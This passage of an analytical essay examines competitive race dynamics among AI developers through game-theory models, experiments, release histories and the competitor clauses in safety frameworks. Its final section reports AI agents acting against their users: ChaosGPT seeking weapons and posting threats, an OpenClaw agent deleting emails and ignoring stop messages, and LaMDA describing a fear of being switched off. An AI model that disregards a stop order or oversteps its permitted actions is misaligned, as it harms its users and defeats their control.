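Bostrom and his coauthors themselves raise the main objection to the principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and his coauthors answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better,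 and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias toward acting alone did them good. Neither reply shows that unilateral action is harmful on average. But the average matters less for an AI release that might be irreversible and disastrous, because the gains from many good leaks could not make up for it.

The 40% figure also assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and run similar tests will often be right or wrong together, which makes a lone mistaken release less likely. But competition makes further releases more likely, because one company's release gives the other nine a new reason to follow.

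Fear of a rival can also change a careful person's mind. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about the idea, which led to the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

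Sharing information reduces the unilateralist's curse but increases the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. The two results are compatible because they concern different information. Developers who compare evidence about a system's dangers are less likely to underestimate them, whereas learning how close their rivals are puts them under more competitive pressure. However, a company that explains why its new model is dangerous usually also reveals how capable the model is.

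### When cooperation pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask when a selfish company would choose to be careful. The answer depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful and on the payoffs in the four possible cases. Suppose a company faces these payoffs, which are invented:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
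|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company is careless | 8 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful is worth 10p and being careless is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). The company should therefore be careful if p is above two thirds. If mutual carelessness became more dangerous, so that its payoff fell from 4 to 1, the threshold would fall to one third. But if being careless while the rival was careful were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would do better by being careless whatever the value of p.

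People can try to change each of these numbers. Askell and her coauthors list five conditions that favor cooperation: companies trust each other, gain a lot when everyone is careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and lose a lot when everyone is careless. Liability for accidents, for example, reduces what a careless company can gain. Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but they do not compete to cut safety. Askell and her coauthors think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

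Repetition also helps, because companies that compete again with every new model can build trust and punish a rival that breaks it. But this works only if they can tell whether the rival kept its word, and companies that sincerely want to be careful may still disagree about what being careful means.

### Two states and a possible pause

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster scores zero, the same as getting nothing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let it be much worse. Their preprint, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, concerns two states that could develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically important field. Four numbers describe the situation:

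- Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ (sigma) is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build such a system, which makes the result of the race harder to predict.

Each state either pauses or races. Racing increases a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by C.

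| Outcome | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both race |

In the preprint's model, two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust case, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers these boundaries to 0.8 and 5.9. Leaders who announce that whoever wins AI will win everything therefore make a pause harder, if other governments believe them.

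The problem is different when one state is ahead. With C = 2 and a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which the laggard considers worth the risk.

In a column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha applied this result to Amodei's proposal that the United States slow down while using export controls on chips to stay ahead of China. Sinha argued that the laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. He is right about the laggard's choice in this model, but that choice matters less as the gap grows. The lead helps only if the leader uses it to pause. With a lead of 0.5, a racing laggard would win only about 3% of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 5.7% to 0.4%.

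The exact boundaries are unreliable because Roussel and colleagues based the 15% risk on expert surveys whose answers varied widely. If racing carried a 5% risk and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, two equal states would need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 before a joint pause became stable. The "pause" is also milder than the word suggests, because one state still eventually wins when both choose it. The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause, as in the 2013 model.

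Their broader point holds up better. A race between states is a trap only if their leaders think losing is worse than risking catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) adds that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. If it would, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Such an advantage would also require capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because cooperation offers most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

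These arguments may persuade a government that already takes the danger seriously, but not one that puts the risk near zero and so considers only the benefits of winning. The post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives readers sliders to enter their own estimates of the risk of catastrophe. This is sensible, because people with different estimates are in effect playing games with different payoffs.

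### Why a company might join a race it wishes nobody had started

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they all still race, although reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first.

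A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner gains 10 if all goes well, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. Reaching AGI is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to the winner. But if nine other firms are racing, a tenth firm that stays out still faces the 20% risk and expects −20. If it joins and has a one-in-ten chance of winning, it expects −19.2. So it joins, even though it would get 0 if nobody raced.

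Shared harm therefore restrains a keeper only if its own choice changes the risk. Either of two superpowers can make a catastrophe much less likely by pausing, but one company among ten can do little, and its managers may believe, perhaps correctly, that their restraint would be wasted. But the example assumes that the tenth firm adds no danger, which is unrealistic. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe by even one percentage point, the firm would lose more than it gained and should stay out.

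In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda use their model to explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. In the model, a rule that slows every firm down can leave each of them better off. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals also slow down a little because they have less to fear from it.

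In Dziuda's model, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. This can still reduce the danger in a market with few firms, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but it increases the danger in a crowded market. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by making private firms more careful.

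### Experiments with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game online in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

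How safely people played did not differ significantly between a maximum of 60% and one of 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. A test of the players' general attitude to risk did not predict what they did either.

The rules make this less surprising. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player takes the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing it, for an expected score of about 99 points. Always choosing Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe would bring only about 12. When the winner takes everything, one Unsafe choice can be enough to win, and the high risk attached to repeated Unsafe choices does little to deter it.

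The researchers then looked for other patterns. If a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker. It was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

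This fits the 2013 model's results for close races, but Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. All the players had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, which would be s = 1 in the release condition, and people still took the risk. Executives bear less of the harm than these players did, but they also have advisers, regulators and longer than a few minutes to decide.

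Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game with two to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models. Some models could repeat the rules perfectly but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, and changing the required answer format could change their choices, so the results are weak evidence of what a company would do.

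*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes more realistic simulation games in which people acted as governments and companies. When governments left companies free to build AI as they liked, races could develop between companies alone. In virtually all the games with a race, humanity's survival depended on a roll of the dice. Prospects were best when players recognized the problem early, built trust over years and finally agreed on treaties that each side could verify.

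### Whether the race has a finish line

Most of these models assume that the race ends when one developer wins. Askell and her coauthors doubt that this describes AI. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also be a permanent contest to stay ahead.

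The evidence up to 2026 fits a permanent contest better than a race with a final winner. If open-weight models trail the leaders by 6 to 12 months, as the estimates in the first section suggest, being first has brought only a temporary lead, not permanent control of the market. This weakens the case for taking an enormous risk to win any one round. But the pressure to release returns with every new model, and a company that gives way slightly each time may end up much less cautious than it intended.

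One developer could still win the race permanently. If an AI system could improve itself quickly enough, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. This possibility can affect behavior now even if nobody is sure it will happen. A company that thinks there is a 10% chance of a final prize worth trillions of dollars will spend a great deal to stay in the race.

### The race to the top

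All the race models also assume that safety work slows developers down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that safety brings commercial rewards, which can start a "Race to the Top". Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited, he writes, joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

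In the payoff table above, this would raise the value of being careful while a rival is careless. A company that attracts the best researchers through its safety work may even move faster than its rivals. Amodei still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and accepts that his strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but by staying in the lead it also speeds up the whole field.

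The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is running two races at once, encouraging other companies both to copy its safety practices and to build superintelligence faster. This might be worthwhile if those practices were good enough, but he thinks they are badly inadequate. He also notes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, admits a company can lead by example from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

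Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but suspects that Anthropic's rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about safety, because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company values. The effect would still improve safety for as long as the rivals believed that recruits cared.

Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and nobody has measured how large the effect is. The effect probably exists for practices that applicants can see and judge, such as publishing safety research. It should be much weaker for a decision to cut a secret test from six weeks to two, since few people outside the company would know about it.

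Customers are also poor judges of safety. Askell and her coauthors compare advanced AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate. Even a well-informed customer may not care about harm to somebody else. Sinha makes this point about a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. Some executives had said that customers would abandon misaligned agents, but these agents had attacked outsiders, and a customer whose work gets done has little commercial reason to leave.

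### How experts rate the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers, over three rounds from September to November 2025. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

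On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated that if governments and companies carried on as they were, there was a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would lead to catastrophe by 2030. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

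The estimate may well be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they rated only the risks they knew about. Such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The $100 billion threshold also includes events far smaller than the disasters in the race models. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

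The experts were relatively hopeful about reducing the risk from competition. They thought the chance of it causing a catastrophe would fall to 7% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts. With the same efforts, the chance would still be 12% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. But reducing the number of competitors could concentrate power, which the experts gave an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed, and 11% even with such efforts.

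## Release decisions and safety promises, 2019 to early 2026

Between 2019 and early 2026, AI developers made several release decisions that changed what their rivals did, and most of them pushed the industry toward earlier or wider release. From 2023, the leading companies also published promises about when they would hold a system back, but they soon added exceptions that depended on what their rivals did.

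### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. The company released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, along with the training data and code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this decision to fear that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam.

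OpenAI admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May it released a version about a quarter of the full size, partly because many others could already train something similar. By August, when it released one about half the full size, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None of them had published a full-size copy, and two other teams had adopted staged release for their own models.

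This restraint failed within days, when two recent graduates of Brown University published a full-size replica. OpenAI released the original in November. By then larger models were available, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had also asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size model 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish. But the quarter-size model had scored only 6.07. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can approve a series of small changes that add up to a large one.

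The delay did produce useful research. Partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI found that its best detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which was not enough to rely on the detector alone. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, lists what the company learned from partners among its reasons for publishing the larger models. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

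Some critics thought the delay was a publicity stunt, and the feared flood of fake news did not arrive. But OpenAI lost very little by waiting nine months. It had no commercial product in 2019, so its gain from release, G in the release condition, was small.

### ChatGPT and the hurried responses

By November 2022 OpenAI was selling access to its models and had already trained GPT-4. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives worried a rival might release a chatbot first. On November 30 the company released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, online for free. It said it wanted to get feedback from users and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Within two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

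Google had built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public. In December 2022 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small startup because a mistake would do more damage to its reputation. But the same month its management declared a "code red", and in January The New York Times reported on plans to speed up reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6. A promotional video showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

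Google's technology was hardly any safer in February than it had been in November. But by February, Google risked losing search users to chatbots if it waited.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing on February 7, 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". In long conversations the chatbot became erratic and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Because Microsoft had kept the model on its own servers, it was able to limit conversations to five turns and then begin loosening the limit a few days later.

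OpenAI knew that its releases could speed up the race. Before launching GPT-4, it asked expert forecasters how to reduce this effect, and they suggested waiting another six months and publicizing the model less. OpenAI published their advice in its GPT-4 safety report but released the model anyway in March 2023.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. The company wanted researchers without huge computing budgets to be able to study such models, but to prevent misuse it gave the weights only to people whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan.

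By the middle of March, a programmer had made LLaMA run on an ordinary laptop, and researchers at Stanford had turned the smallest version into a capable chatbot for less than $600. The Stanford team soon took its public demo offline over cost and safety concerns, but the leaked weights kept circulating. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked in much the same way the year before. Solaiman concludes that a staged release needs protection against leaks from the beginning.

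Meta responded by becoming more open. It published Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023 and a much larger model, with 405 billion parameters, a year later. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness would make AI safer and spread its benefits, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. He also pointed out that Meta did not earn its money by selling access to models. Publishing them therefore lost it little revenue and put pressure on companies that did sell access. In July 2025, however, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which superintelligent systems it published.

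### DeepSeek R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming. The license allowed almost any use. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that keeping a technology closed gives only a temporary advantage and that openness helps attract talented people. The company was also trying to catch up with American rivals while US export controls restricted the chips it could buy.

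A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The model had weak safeguards. Researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on it, and it refused none of them.

Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and announced that the company would "pull up some releases". It is unclear how much he moved forward, because OpenAI had already planned to launch its next model, o3-mini, around the end of January. The competitor had a clearer effect on OpenAI's attitude to open weights. Altman wrote that month that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. In July he delayed its planned open model for more safety tests, explaining that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b three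 weeks later.

### The case for release

OpenAI has long argued that developers should deploy AI gradually, so that people and institutions have time to adapt while the systems are still fairly weak. Developers also learn things from real use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. If a model fails badly once in every 100,000 conversations, a developer that tests 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. A service with 10 million conversations a day will produce about 100 such failures on the first day.

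Gradual deployment is a good way to learn about failures when each one is small and the developer can respond, as Microsoft did with Bing. But nobody should want to learn from experience about failures that could kill thousands of people. Gradual deployment also gives society less time to adapt if each release prompts rivals to hurry.

Open weights have different advantages. Anyone can study the model without the developer's permission, a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and no company or government can cut off everyone who uses it. These benefits are large, especially for people who would otherwise depend on a few American firms.

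But outside scrutiny helps less with open-weight models than with ordinary open-source software. People install a fix for a flawed web browser because they want to be safe, but someone using a model to design a weapon will keep the flawed version. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework acknowledged that a dangerous model might never pass the required misuse tests if the company published its weights, because users could train the safeguards away. The benefits of openness were probably worth this risk for models as weak as GPT-2 or LLaMA, but publishing the weights of a model that could help start a pandemic is much harder to defend.

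### Promises to hold back

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first major safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined AI Safety Levels, based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and placed Anthropic's own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised not to train one until it could protect the weights from most thieves, and not to deploy one until experts had tried hard to misuse it and failed.

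Anthropic promised to pause if its models improved faster than its safeguards. It would test the models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which was sensible because a company is unlikely to pause if doing so would bankrupt it.

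Under a footnote in Anthropic's policy, catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. The new wording, still in use in May 2025, no longer required a rogue state to be involved. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's stated reason was that its own model would then add only a little risk.

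OpenAI introduced a similar clause in its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If a rival's model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases existing risks of "severe harm", and "Critical" if it creates new kinds of risk of such harm. "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

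In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the stricter safeguards for future models are now recommendations, which Anthropic cannot commit to following alone. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, note that Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause.

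| Framework | What allows weaker safeguards | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and governments | Its reasons, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival at or near a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | The board, after consulting the Trust | The overall risk from AI, including its own |
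| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No special trigger for the industry-wide recommendations | The chief executive and a safety officer; the board and Trust must also approve if rivals' risks are a major reason | A report on the risks, benefits and competitors |

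The Trust is a body outside the company that receives its safety reports and advises on changes to the policy.

Under its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But the framework gives OpenAI's leaders a great deal of control. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leaders appoint its members and can decide without it.

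OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that develops one. Rivals can influence a decision even if OpenAI never uses the clause, because the advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

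Anthropic's 2026 policy still promises, in an appendix about competitors, to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances. For now, that term means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This resembles the 2013 race model, in which a larger lead allows a team to be safer.

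Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. One careless or secretive competitor would release Anthropic from this promise. If there were ten competitors and each independently had a 90% chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all ten would meet it would be about 35%. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the appendix.

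### Why a conditional promise fails the group

A safety promise that depends on what rivals do can be reasonable even for a company that cares about everyone. In the first section's example, release would earn the company $2 billion but cause $10 billion of expected harm, so such a company should hold back. But if a rival has already released something similar, and a second release would add only a tenth as much risk, the expected harm falls to $1 billion and the company should release.

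This kind of promise becomes a problem when every company makes it. Suppose each of the 12 companies from the first section has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system in a given year. If no company responds to another's release, the expected number of releases that year is 0.6. If any release makes all the others follow, there is a 46% chance that all 12 systems come out, and the expected number is 5.5. The promises then restrain the careful companies only as long as the least careful one also holds back.

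Conditional promises can also deter companies from releasing first, because a company that knows its rivals will follow has less to gain by doing so. This works poorly against a company that is far behind, or one that expects to gain customers even if everyone follows.

The argument that another release adds little risk is much stronger for misuse than for a system that acts against its developer's wishes. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model, so a second unguarded model adds little risk if the first is just as good. But each additional system could cause an accident by itself. OpenAI's clause covers both kinds of risk, though a strict reading of its condition on overall risk would rule out many dangerous releases.

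Companies must also judge each other's safeguards from outside, and they have a reason to underestimate them. If two companies took turns cutting their safeguards to match the other's, and underestimated the other's by 10% each time, five cuts would leave safeguards at 59% of their original level. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would not prevent this if OpenAI misjudged how protective the rival was. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first would help if the company took it seriously.

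### The companies' defense

Anthropic argues that a careful company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It says this situation had not yet arisen by February 2026 but looked likely enough to prepare for.

This could well be true of a particular company, but almost every developer believes the world is better off if it leads. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they did not trust Google with the technology, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Each new careful company also became another competitor. A company that uses this argument is judging its own importance, and its investors will rarely object if it overestimates it. A week before the revision, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic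 was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

Anthropic has better arguments about the old policy's design. Anthropic (2026) defends the revision by explaining that its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show the risk was high either. Some future safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organization RAND has concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

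The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Under the new policy, it can publicly report that the risk is high and still go ahead. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause even under the old policy. They think honesty about the risk is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

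They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. The public, and perhaps regulators, would have noticed a broken promise to pause, but they may not notice an alarming paragraph in a long report. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy, but many people thought the promise was binding, and the company did not correct them.

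The policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with forcing the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, before it was sure that its models needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original. The promises changed behavior when they were manageable to keep, but Anthropic dropped the most demanding one before its commitment to it was tested.

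### Shorter tests and late reports

A framework protects people only if the developer tests its models thoroughly before releasing them. OpenAI spent about six months testing and improving GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023. Before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, the safety team had to fit its main tests into one week, employees told The Washington Post. One of them complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but said the launch had been stressful for its teams.

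In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's next major model, o3. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its new framework shortly after these reports that safety reviews had become much shorter.

Most of these accounts come from anonymous insiders, who may have been unhappy with the company for other reasons. OpenAI also explained, reasonably, that it had automated many of its tests. Its framework combines automated tests for frequent releases with slower investigations by experts when the advisory group asks for them. A computer can repeat a known test in hours, but it is less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought to test for, which was the kind that had taken two months to find in GPT-4.

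Several safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 in April, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one about six weeks later.

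A company that reports late may still have run the tests, but outsiders who see the evidence only after a release cannot use it to object beforehand. OpenAI had promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, but it also decided which releases counted as frontier.

More time for testing would not solve the whole problem. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to measure how much its models helped people with biological work, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic writes that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

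## Users and customers who remove limits, 2022–2026

A developer that offers a model to the public gives its customers some power over containment. A user decides which accounts an agent may open and whether it has to ask before acting. A company that downloads a model's weights chooses which safeguards to run with it, and a large customer can press a developer to drop limits from a contract. Most of these people find that the limits interfere with a job they want done, and few want to set an AI free.

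### Moral concern and attachment

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, began testing the chatbot LaMDA for hateful language in late 2021. After long conversations in which LaMDA described feelings and a fear of being switched off, he decided it was a person. In April 2022 he made this case to Google's executives, who rejected it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to congressional staff. Google put him on leave in June, and he published a transcript. In July Google fired him for breaking its data security rules.

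Most experts thought Lemoine was wrong, since a model trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any. But a keeper's beliefs affect what he does even when they are wrong. In 2016 Sotala had no example of anyone freeing an AI on principle. Lemoine comes close, because he took an AI's side against its owner, but he asked for much less than release. He wanted Google to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it and to treat it as an employee instead of property. He probably could not have released it anyway, because testing a chatbot does not require access to its weights.

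Attachment has had more effect among users. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many people thought of GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI had earlier reversed the model's April update, and by November several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, to more protests, although it said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

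The protesters could not run GPT-4o themselves, because OpenAI had kept the weights. They could still make it expensive for OpenAI to withdraw the model, so commercial pressure may keep a public service running even when it is technically easy to switch off. OpenAI would presumably have resisted the protests if GPT-4o had been helping people build weapons, but resisting would be harder if the company suspected a danger and could not yet prove it.

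### Provocation

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT to see what would happen. It ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's models plan a task and carry it out step by step. The user gave it goals that included destroying humanity and let it run without asking for approval at each step, despite a warning that it might do things the user would not have authorized. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, focused on the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested, tried to recruit another AI agent (which refused) and posted threats on Twitter.

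The joke harmed nobody, as the user probably expected. Sotala did not list amusement among the motives, perhaps because it seems too silly to matter. But very few people need to act on it. If one user in ten million tries something similar with each new agent, an agent with 100 million users will have ten people trying it. Such a joke is safe only while the system is too weak to carry it out or refuses to try.

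### Convenience

Far more people give an agent freedom because it saves them time. OpenClaw, a free agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, became popular in January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can work with the user's email, calendar and files. It becomes more useful as the user connects more of these. People connected their accounts even though the project's documentation warned that no setup was perfectly secure.

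In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and to wait for her approval. She trusted the agent because it had done this well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails and kept deleting them after she messaged it to stop, so she ran to the computer and stopped it there. She called the incident a rookie mistake.

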